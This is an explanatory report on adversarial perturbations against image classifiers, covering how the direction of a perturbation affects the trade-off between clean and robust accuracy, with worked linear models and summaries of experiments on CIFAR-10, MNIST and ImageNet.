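# How the direction of adversarial perturbations affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

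## What is the trade-off, and what is the direction of a perturbation?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns images. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat so that people still see a cat but the classifier (the model that sorts pictures into classes) labels it a truck. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the usual remedy, which is to train the model on such inputs. This works up to a point, but a classifier trained to withstand small changes usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. This is the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. Its size may depend on whether the changes point along features that carry meaning or along directions that look like noise. Researchers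 disagree about this partly because they use the word "semantic" for different things.

### Attacks, defences and two kinds of accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A perturbation, written δ, is a vector of 3,072 numbers that an attacker adds to the image, and it has a size and a direction.

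The attacker's changes must be restricted, since otherwise he could replace the cat with a truck. The perturbation set, written Δ, contains all the changes he may make, and a number ε, the budget, limits their size. Under the ℓ∞ rule, no single colour value may change by more than ε. The usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the ℓ2 rule, ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ and is usually 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Both rules limit the size of a change but not its direction. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that other sets are possible, such as rotations and smooth deformations, and that the right choice depends on the application.

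Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can search the whole set, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this figure is an upper bound, because an attack not yet invented might succeed where the known ones failed.

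The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image or at a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong the model is) with respect to the input values, which gives the direction of the small change that would raise the loss fastest. It takes a short step in that direction, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the perturbation set, and repeats. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), for example, uses steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, and tests its finished models with 20 and with 100 steps.

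Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Write θ for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its label and L for the loss. Training then looks for

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates afresh at each step against the model as it currently stands. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs that the attack has produced.

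Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, most visibly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With so few images, the perturbed copies act as extra data. The benefit shrank as they added images and eventually turned into a loss. On the full training sets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and larger perturbation budgets lowered it more.

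PGD can overstate a model's robustness if its settings make the attack too weak. Most researchers therefore report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The paper behind *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks models using AutoAttack, describes the set as a mixture of white-box attacks, which have access to the inside of the model, and black-box attacks, which only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under fifty steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The same paper reports a network trained against a one-step attack that had a clean accuracy of 84.89% and a robust accuracy of 0%. That network might seem to have escaped the trade-off if it were tested only on clean images and the one-step attack.

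AutoAttack has critics too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a milder test because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so the results did not distinguish between them. The paper also cites earlier complaints that AutoAttack alters images enough to be easily detected. A fixed test also encourages people to design defences that suit it, which is why the maintainers of *RobustBench* also welcome attacks that outsiders design against a particular defence.

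### How much accuracy robustness costs

Ordinary training gives no protection. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network, at 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget. The network from the 2018 paper that made PGD training the standard method has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy.

Both numbers have since gone up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with the 4/255 budget, the most robust model reaches 78.80% and 62.12%. Both models come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses the small fluctuations of each internal feature around its average in networks that are already adversarially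 trained. The best ordinary classifiers in the comparison score 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, so the clean accuracy of the two robust models is 5.9 and 12.2 points lower.

Part of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of network. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points over all the CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ budget and 8.52 points over the ImageNet ones. These figures are rough because about half of the matches use a related architecture, since nobody has published a clean score for the exact one. The ordinary ImageNet networks also follow an older training recipe, which probably makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is.

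The leaderboard also stops in 2024 and is incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, for a very large vision transformer trained on billions of web images. Both figures are higher than those of the ImageNet leader in Bunzel's list. So scale and data can shift the whole trade-off curve, which is the set of clean and robust accuracy pairs that a method reaches as its settings vary.

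Research on training methods often uses far smaller networks, with quite different accuracies. With PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists one established method at 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy and another at 81.90% and 49.40%. The second method is 0.79 points better on clean images and 0.69 points worse under attack, which is a small example of the trade-off if the differences are not due to chance.

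Clean accuracy falls as the perturbation budget ε grows. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports clean accuracies of 89.02%, 85.71% and 79.81% for a fast training method at ε = 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This makes benchmark tables a poor guide to the effect of direction. On CIFAR-10 with matched architectures, Bunzel finds an average loss of clean accuracy of 3.50 points under the ℓ2 rule and 7.59 under the ℓ∞ rule. The two rules differ mainly in how strong an attack they allow, because a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Isolating the effect of direction requires holding the size fixed and restricting where the perturbation may point.

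### Four meanings of "semantic direction"

Researchers who do restrict the direction often call some directions semantic and others not. They mean at least four different things by it.

One is a *classification direction*, meaning a direction in input space along which the model's class scores change strongly, whether or not a person sees any meaning in it. For a neural network, this direction varies from image to image, and the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels gives it. PGD follows gradients, so nearly every successful attack is semantic in this sense, whatever it looks like.

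Other authors define direction relative to the *data manifold*, the low-dimensional surface on or near which real data are assumed to lie. Most points in the 3,072-dimensional space look like static, and real photographs differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting, shape and background. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class spread over only about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. An on-manifold perturbation turns one plausible image into another, while an off-manifold perturbation produces an implausible one. An on-manifold perturbation need not change the class. It might, for example, only turn a cat's head.

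The *signal direction* is the direction along which the true classes differ in the data, regardless of what the model has learned. In a simple data set, it might be the line from the average cat image to the average truck image. A classifier may have learned this direction, only part of it, or something else.

Finally, a change such as longer ears or striped fur may be semantic because people recognise it. But people can miss useful differences between classes. A regularity far too faint to see in any one pixel can still separate two classes if it runs through thousands of pixels.

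These meanings overlap often enough that authors slip from one to another, but none of them implies the rest.

### What restricting the direction does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how much the direction of a perturbation matters. The classifier computes the score w·x + b for an input x, where w holds one weight per input value, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an example with true label y, also +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x + b). The margin is positive when the answer is right, and the attacker tries to push it below zero. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the margin by y(w·δ).

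Suppose the attacker may only use perturbations that lie in some subspace V and have Euclidean length at most ε. Let Pw be the projection of w onto V, that is, the part of w that lies inside V. The rest of w is at right angles to everything in V and contributes nothing, so w·δ = Pw·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Hence

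fall in the margin ≤ ε‖Pw‖.

The attacker reaches this limit with δ = −yε Pw/‖Pw‖, which uses the whole budget in the direction of −yPw. The largest fall is ε‖w‖ when V is the whole space, and zero, whatever the budget, when V is orthogonal to w. If the attacker is instead bounded in the ℓ∞ norm and can change only some of the input values, the limit is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those values.

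In 3,072 dimensions, the component of the weight vector w along a random direction is typically about 1/√3072, or one fifty-fifth, of the length of w. Random noise therefore rarely fools a classifier that a computed perturbation of the same size fools easily. The two may look alike on a screen, but only the computed perturbation lines up with the weights.

Only the classification direction appears in the formula, so the manifold, the signal and human perception don't affect how far the margin falls. They do affect how much clean accuracy a defence loses. To defend against perturbations in V, the classifier has to shrink Pw relative to its margins, and this lowers clean accuracy only if the data inside V help to tell the classes apart.

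A direction can be semantic to a classifier and in no other sense. Suppose every image has two pixels. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. Classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) give the same answer on every such image, so they have the same clean accuracy. But an attacker can reverse the (1, 5) classifier's answer by changing the second pixel by a little over 0.2, whereas the (1, 0) classifier's answer reverses only if the first pixel changes by more than 1. The second pixel is a strong classification direction for the (1, 5) classifier, even though no real image varies along it and nobody would see anything meaningful in it. Setting its weight to zero removes the weakness without reducing clean accuracy. In an image with thousands of pixels, leftover weights of this kind would add up to a pattern that looks like noise.

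Real networks show at least the outward signs of this. In the conference version of their paper, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots look very noisy for ordinarily trained networks, but follow features that people recognise for adversarially trained ones. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network assigned more than 90% confidence to a class such as "cat", and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For an ordinarily trained network, the images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class on the same measure. The starting noise already fills nearly all the dimensions, so the procedure itself probably inflates the figure. Even so, the network can confidently classify an image as a cat when it still looks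 like noise to a person.

None of this proves that noise-like directions carry no signal. Researchers disagree about whether they carry any in real images, and it is easy to construct data in which they do.

### A model in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known theoretical account of the trade-off. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

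With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when chance moves it more than three standard deviations toward zero. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one therefore has a clean accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

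Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to ε = 0.06. The attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This shift would be very hard to notice in any one feature, because the standard deviation is 1. But it moves the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the averaging classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves at worst from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94. Its sign doesn't change, so the classifier that relies on it stays at 95% accuracy.

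The theorem shows that, against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − e has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches, so the bound is tight there.

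The factor of 19 has a simple origin. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. In 95% of cases the strong feature still reads +1. Such an input is indistinguishable from an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature happens to be wrong, which is something that occurs in 5% of −1 examples. A classifier has to give both inputs the same answer. If it answers +1, it gets the common attacked inputs right and the rare clean ones wrong, and the ratio of common to rare is 95 to 5. More training data cannot help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. (One can object that an attacker who makes +1 examples look like −1 examples has changed the right answer.)

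Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while the robust one dropped pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they trained an ordinary classifier on the well-correlated pixels alone, it was robust without adversarial training. As they added more pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell. These results on real data matched the model, though MNIST is a very easy data set and a linear classifier is the simplest kind.

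The paper's theorem concerns an attacker who can change every feature. The following calculation uses the paper's model but is not one of its results. With the same budget of 0.06, an attacker who can change only the strong feature doesn't reduce either classifier's accuracy. The averaging classifier gives that feature no weight, so it stays at 99.9%. The strong-feature classifier is unaffected because moving the feature from 1 to 0.94 doesn't change its sign. The averaging classifier then has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy, so there is no trade-off. If the attacker can instead change only the weak features, the full trade-off returns.

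| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust, attacker changes any feature | Robust, weak features only | Robust, strong feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Uses the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The same pattern holds for a less extreme classifier. The most accurate classifier possible on clean data from this model puts a weight of about 2.94 on the strong feature and 0.06 on each weak one. By the same arithmetic, it scores 99.95% on clean data, about 0.5% against the unrestricted attacker, and 99.94% against the attacker who can change only the strong feature.

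The weak features and the second pixel of the two-pixel example are both classification directions for a classifier that is accurate on clean data, and a perturbation along either would look like noise. But only the weak features carry signal, so giving them up lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points, while giving up the second pixel doesn't lower it at all.

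## Are networks attacked along the directions they classify with?

A linear classifier is always attacked along the direction it classifies with, because its weight vector w determines both the score and the direction of the most damaging perturbation. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so an attack on one image might use directions that play no part in classifying others. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that attacks mostly use the same directions as classification, which this report calls classification directions. They concluded that suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy. Their experiments support the finding well, but they support the conclusion only for a network that is not retrained.

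### Finding the directions

Jetley and colleagues wanted directions that matter to a whole class rather than to a single image. They chose a target class, such as "frog", and ran DeepFool on images that the network assigns to other classes. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label. It treats the network as linear near the image, steps to where the boundary would be if that were true, and repeats until the label changes. It ends almost exactly on the boundary between "frog" and the image's original class.

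At each boundary point they computed the Hessian of the difference between the two class scores. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and it describes how the function bends. They averaged the Hessians over all the images and took the eigenvectors of the average. Each eigenvector is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the score difference bends along it. A direction is flat if its eigenvalue is near zero.

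If the decision boundary curves towards an image along some direction, a long enough step in that direction has to cross it. A single direction can push most images across the boundary if it curves the same way near most of them.

The network's scores changed as this argument predicts. Moving along the most positively curved direction for a class raised that class's score for nearly any starting image, usually whether the pattern was added or subtracted. For example, a CIFAR-10 network classified a deer with mild diamond striping as a frog. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat directions hardly changed the scores. The network uses the curved directions to classify images, even though a person who sees them displayed as pictures would find only simple textures with no obvious connection to frogs.

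"Curvature" is a loose term here. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compares the curvature formulas in earlier work, including the 2018 method that Jetley and colleagues adapted, and finds that they differ from one another and come without derivations. Jetley and colleagues also simplified the method by leaving out a projection onto the boundary's tangent plane. Their main result doesn't depend on the formula, though. They repeated the analysis without second derivatives by stacking the DeepFool perturbations of many images into a matrix and taking its singular vectors, which are the directions in which the perturbations mostly point. The accuracy results followed the same pattern.

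### Accuracy and attacks inside a subspace

To test whether the network classifies with these directions, Jetley and colleagues removed everything else from the images without changing the network. They collected a number of directions per class in a matrix Q with orthonormal columns and replaced each image x by QQᵀx, the part of x that lies in the subspace these directions span.

Accuracy rose quickly with the most curved directions, and in many cases relatively few of them determined most of the network's decisions. The flattest directions contributed far less. Training and test accuracy were almost the same over the most curved directions and differed only over the less important ones. This is evidence against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they have memorised chance features of the training set, since the most vulnerable directions are the ones that generalise best.

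They then projected attacks onto the same subspaces and measured how much of each perturbation's length fell inside. They tested DeepFool and a one-step gradient attack, as well as universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. The share of the length inside a subspace closely followed the network's accuracy in that subspace.

That result alone is not very surprising, because all these attacks use gradients and so pick the directions to which the network responds most. In a stricter experiment, "confined DeepFool", Jetley and colleagues forced the attack to work without those directions. At each step they projected the gradients onto a chosen subspace, so that DeepFool looked for the shortest perturbation inside it. On MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets, the attack needed longer perturbations in subspaces that held little of the images than in subspaces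 that held much of them. In the examples they show from CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the attack was most effective where a person could still recognise the object in the projected image. So a subspace can hold the visible content of images even though adversarial perturbations inside it look meaningless.

An attacker confined to a small subspace is at a disadvantage even when the subspace is random, so comparisons between subspaces have to account for their dimension. For a linear classifier with d inputs, the projection of the weight vector w onto a random k-dimensional subspace has about √(k/d) of w's length, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found the same scaling in deep networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the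 perturbation's ℓ2 norm was limited to ε, the success of PGD in random subspaces depended on ε√(k/d). In the ℓ∞ tests, the attacker could change only a random selection of the input values, and success on ImageNet dropped sharply only when the selection fell below about 10% of them.

Random subspaces of equal size are therefore about equally useful to an attacker, but the subspaces that Jetley and colleagues chose differ in usefulness. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, explain this difference for a broad family of two-class networks. They prove a lower bound on the share of inputs whose classification perturbations within a subspace can change. The bound depends on the model's margins and on how well the subspace lines up with the model's gradients. This is consistent with the finding that attacks leave the data manifold, because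 a direction can change a class score strongly and still lead away from real images.

### Discarding directions without retraining

If attacks need the classification directions, a defender might try to remove some of them. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network that takes ImageNet pictures 227 pixels on a side. They shrank 2,000 test pictures and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail and with it many directions in input space, then gave them to the unchanged network. They did the same to copies of the pictures with DeepFool perturbations, which they had computed against the network without the resizing step.

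| Pixels per side after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Fooled by original attack | Attack doubled | Attack × 5 | Attack × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

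The original attacks make this look like a good bargain. Shrinking to 200 pixels costs about two points of accuracy and cuts the fooling rate by two thirds. But DeepFool perturbations only just cross the boundary, so a small disturbance is enough to spoil them. When Jetley and colleagues made the perturbations ten times as long, they fooled the network on 88.30% of the images even at 100 pixels. The enlarged perturbations were still only about 1.5% as long as the images. (The fooling rate of the original attack rises as the resolution falls, perhaps because the blurring changes some labels by itself.)

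An attacker who knows about the resizing doesn't need such long perturbations. Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to the directions that the resizing preserves, and report that it was then as effective as before. At 100 pixels, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 9.65 points and protects mainly against attackers who don't know about it.

### Does retraining have to pay the same price?

Jetley and colleagues extend the argument to any attempt to suppress a network's response to its most vulnerable directions. The argument must be roughly right for a fixed network, because its decisions depend on those directions, but a retrained network can use different ones.

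In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the fragile classifier's classification direction is its weight vector (1, 5), which points mostly along the useless second pixel. Deleting this direction from the images gives every image a score of zero, so the classifier can only guess, while keeping only this direction leaves its accuracy perfect. By the projection test, the vulnerable direction is essential. Yet a classifier retrained to weights (1, 0) has the same clean accuracy, and an attacker needs a perturbation about five times as long to fool it. Because the projection test treats (1, 5) as a single direction, it can't separate the part that carries signal from the leftover weight on the second pixel.

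In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) retrained their networks. They studied discriminative directions, along which the training data help to tell the classes apart, which are close to what this report calls signal directions. They measured the margin in a subspace as the length of the shortest perturbation within it that changes the predicted label, using a version of DeepFool confined to that subspace.

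They began with artificial data in which one of 100 dimensions separated the classes and the other 99 held only noise. A network trained on 10,000 examples had a median margin of 2.50 along the useful direction and 12.36 within the other 99 dimensions. So it had mostly learned to ignore the noise, but not completely. They prove why a simple linear classifier doesn't ignore the noise completely either. In any finite training set, the noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and this leaves small weights like the 5 in the two-pixel example.

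For real images, they used subspaces that each contained one band of frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness (low frequencies) to fine pixel-by-pixel detail (high frequencies). On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks had small margins in the low frequencies and large ones in the high frequencies, while on CIFAR-10 the margins were more even. To check that this came from the data and not from the design of the networks, they swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too.

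Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested most directly how much accuracy networks lose when directions are discarded. They filtered CIFAR-10 images to keep only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, a quarter of the total. They tested ordinary networks on the filtered images and then trained new networks on them.

| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Same network, filtered images | Retrained on filtered images, tested on filtered images | Retrained on filtered images, tested on ordinary images |
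|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 84.81% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 84.77% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 88.51% | 89.67% |

Removing the high frequencies lowers DenseNet-121's accuracy by 65.6 points without retraining but by only 4.5 points with it. The retrained network also has large margins in the high frequencies, so it has stopped responding to them. Most of the original network's loss therefore came from relying on the missing directions, rather than from too little information in the remaining ones. The high frequencies do seem to carry some signal, since all three networks lose about four to five points even after retraining. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues don't report how accurate the retrained networks are under an unrestricted attack, which could still use the low frequencies, so the experiment shows how much accuracy is lost by discarding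 directions but not how much robustness is gained.

A network can also learn to classify along a less robust direction when a more robust one would be just as accurate. In another artificial dataset from the same paper, one feature takes the values +s and −s for the two classes. Along a second feature, the classes alternate every 10 units, like stripes. Either feature is enough to classify everything correctly. The networks used the stripes and almost ignored the first feature when s was below 0.2, but switched abruptly to using only the first feature when s was above 0.5. At s = 1, an attacker can cross the first feature's boundary by moving an example little more than 1 unit, while boundaries halfway between the stripes would be 5 units away. Test accuracy was 100% throughout. In this dataset, the networks' vulnerability comes from the solution that training finds and isn't necessary for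 perfect accuracy.

Adversarial training changes which directions a network uses, in a way that is hard to predict from the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations during training had almost all their energy in the low frequencies, but the margins grew most in the high frequencies. The adversarially trained DenseNet-121 had a robust accuracy of 54.86% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and a clean accuracy of 82.90%, ten points below the ordinary network. This drop in clean accuracy is larger than the drop from removing the high frequencies outright, but the two are not directly comparable because adversarial training also has to make the network robust to low-frequency perturbations.

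### A subspace calculated from the weights

All the methods so far find vulnerable directions by attacking the network or differentiating its scores. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, instead calculate them from the network's weights and its activations for a given image. These are also classification directions, in that the network's output is sensitive to them, but the calculation doesn't use the image's label.

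The method relies on a fact about ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero between the layers of many networks. Let z be the vector of values entering a ReLU. If v is a vector of length 1 pointing along the negative part of z, then

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting vvᵀz removes exactly the negative part. The matrix I − vvᵀ differs from the identity by a term of rank one, which means that the term acts along a single direction. (The name "Householder" comes from the related reflection I − 2vvᵀ, which turns z into its absolute values.)

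Johnson and Rim replace every ReLU in the network with such a matrix and multiply out the product. The result is a linear map that is the same for every image, plus a correction that depends on the image. If the network has m ReLU layers, the correction responds to at most m directions in input space. These directions come from taking the negative part of the values at each ReLU layer and carrying it back to the input through the transposed weight matrices, skipping the ReLUs.

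They tested the method on a small convolutional network for MNIST with a clean accuracy of 99.48%. After they rewrote its max-pooling steps (which keep the largest value in each small patch) as ReLUs, the network had seven ReLU layers, which give seven directions for each image, out of 784 dimensions. AutoAttack, with perturbations up to a tenth of the image's Euclidean length, lowered accuracy by 28.01 points, which they call a success rate of 28.01%. When they removed the part of each successful perturbation that lay in that image's seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions instead reduced it only to a median of 25.42% over five trials, which ranged from 25.34% to 25.45%.

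A large part of these perturbations' effect therefore comes from less than 1% of the dimensions. But the random subspace is an easy comparison, because it contains on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length. A comparison with the subspace spanned by the gradients of the ten class scores would be harder, and would show whether the expansion captures anything that ordinary gradients miss. The seven directions are also not especially effective attacks by themselves. Moving images along one direction at a time, with up to three times AutoAttack's budget, succeeded 7.79% of the time, compared with 1.88% for random vectors.

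Johnson and Rim also didn't attack again after removing the subspace. An attacker who had to avoid the seven directions could search the other 777, just as DeepFool could adapt to the shrunken ImageNet pictures. Paiton and colleagues give a reason to expect some success, at least on CIFAR-10, because removing a few directions from an ordinary network leaves many others. For each of 100 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 perturbations. For an ordinary ResNet-50, their published accuracies imply that a perturbation of length 0.25 was enough for 98 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. Adversarial training made all ten directions harder to use. Even a perturbation twice as long was enough for only 28 images along the first direction and 4 along the tenth.

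Johnson and Rim also trained networks with their expansion. They added a penalty for changes in the predicted class when the output moves along vectors from the expansion. These vectors belong to the output side of the correction, so the training does not directly use the seven input directions from the removal test. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40-step PGD.

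| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 2% of image length | Robust, 10% | Robust, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.48% | 98.63% | 71.47% | 17.54% |
| Householder penalty | 99.53% | 98.97% | 88.47% | 60.33% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 99.43% | 98.96% | 92.75% | 72.53% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 99.46% | 99.02% | 93.69% | 76.03% |

With very small budgets the penalty works about as well as PGD training, but with larger ones it falls behind. Johnson and Rim expect this because the expansion describes the network only near the original image. In the first column, the four networks differ by at most ten test images out of 10,000, and even ordinary PGD training shows no clear loss of accuracy, so these results are little evidence that the penalty avoids a trade-off. With standard fixed settings, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. Johnson and Rim reached 99.53% after adjusting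 the training procedure and choosing the network with the best validation accuracy from 25 random starts.

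## Are noise-like perturbations useful features or interference between features?

A perturbation that looks like noise can change a network's answer for two reasons. It may reverse faint patterns that help predict the class, like the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Or it may exploit an accident of how the network stores and combines information, like the leftover weight on the second pixel in the two-pixel example. Either way, the perturbation follows a classification direction. Researchers disagree about whether this is also a signal direction, along which the true classes differ.

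The answer affects how much clean accuracy a network loses when it becomes robust. If it stops responding to a faint but predictive pattern, it loses information, and its clean accuracy falls unless other features supply the same information. It need not lose anything if the pattern was only interference, a side effect of how the network stores its features.

### Predictive patterns that an attacker can reverse

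The best-known argument that noise-like perturbations carry useful features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y·f(x) ] > 0,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

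E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but not under adversarial perturbation. In the Tsipras model with ε = 0.06, the strong feature is robust because its average stays positive, falling from 0.90 to 0.84. A weak feature is non-robust because its average falls from 0.03 to −0.03.

Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets to find out whether real images contain such features. For the "robustified" set, they ran each training image through an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations in the last layer before the class scores. They then changed the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the resulting image the first image's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, any features in it that the robust network doesn't use should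 be useless for predicting that label.

An ordinary network, trained on these images without attacks, had good accuracy on the standard test images both with and without an attack, though it didn't match the adversarially trained network. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images from an ordinary network's activations instead, a network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. So the content of a dataset can make a network robust or fragile. But this experiment doesn't show that the removed patterns were useful, because removing useless patterns could also make a network more robust.

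The second experiment directly tests whether the perturbations are useful features. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then labelled it as that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The whole training set appears mislabelled to a person, since a picture that still looks like a cat might now be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. They did the same with a version of ImageNet that has a few broad classes.

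| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real cats and dogs.

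The version with random target classes has a loophole, which Gabriel Goh investigated in a published comment. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can move by at most 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves it slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from that shift. The version with fixed targets closes the loophole. If every cat is labelled "dog", the feature is still at least 0.9 for these images, so a network that relied on it would classify real cats as dogs and do worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore better evidence that non-robust features are useful than the 63.3% with random targets, even though it is lower.

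Both figures show how well a network can do with the non-robust patterns alone. They don't measure how much clean accuracy a network loses by becoming robust, which depends on what these patterns add to the robust ones. If both kinds carry the same information, a network can give up the non-robust patterns without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues mention an artificial distribution in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

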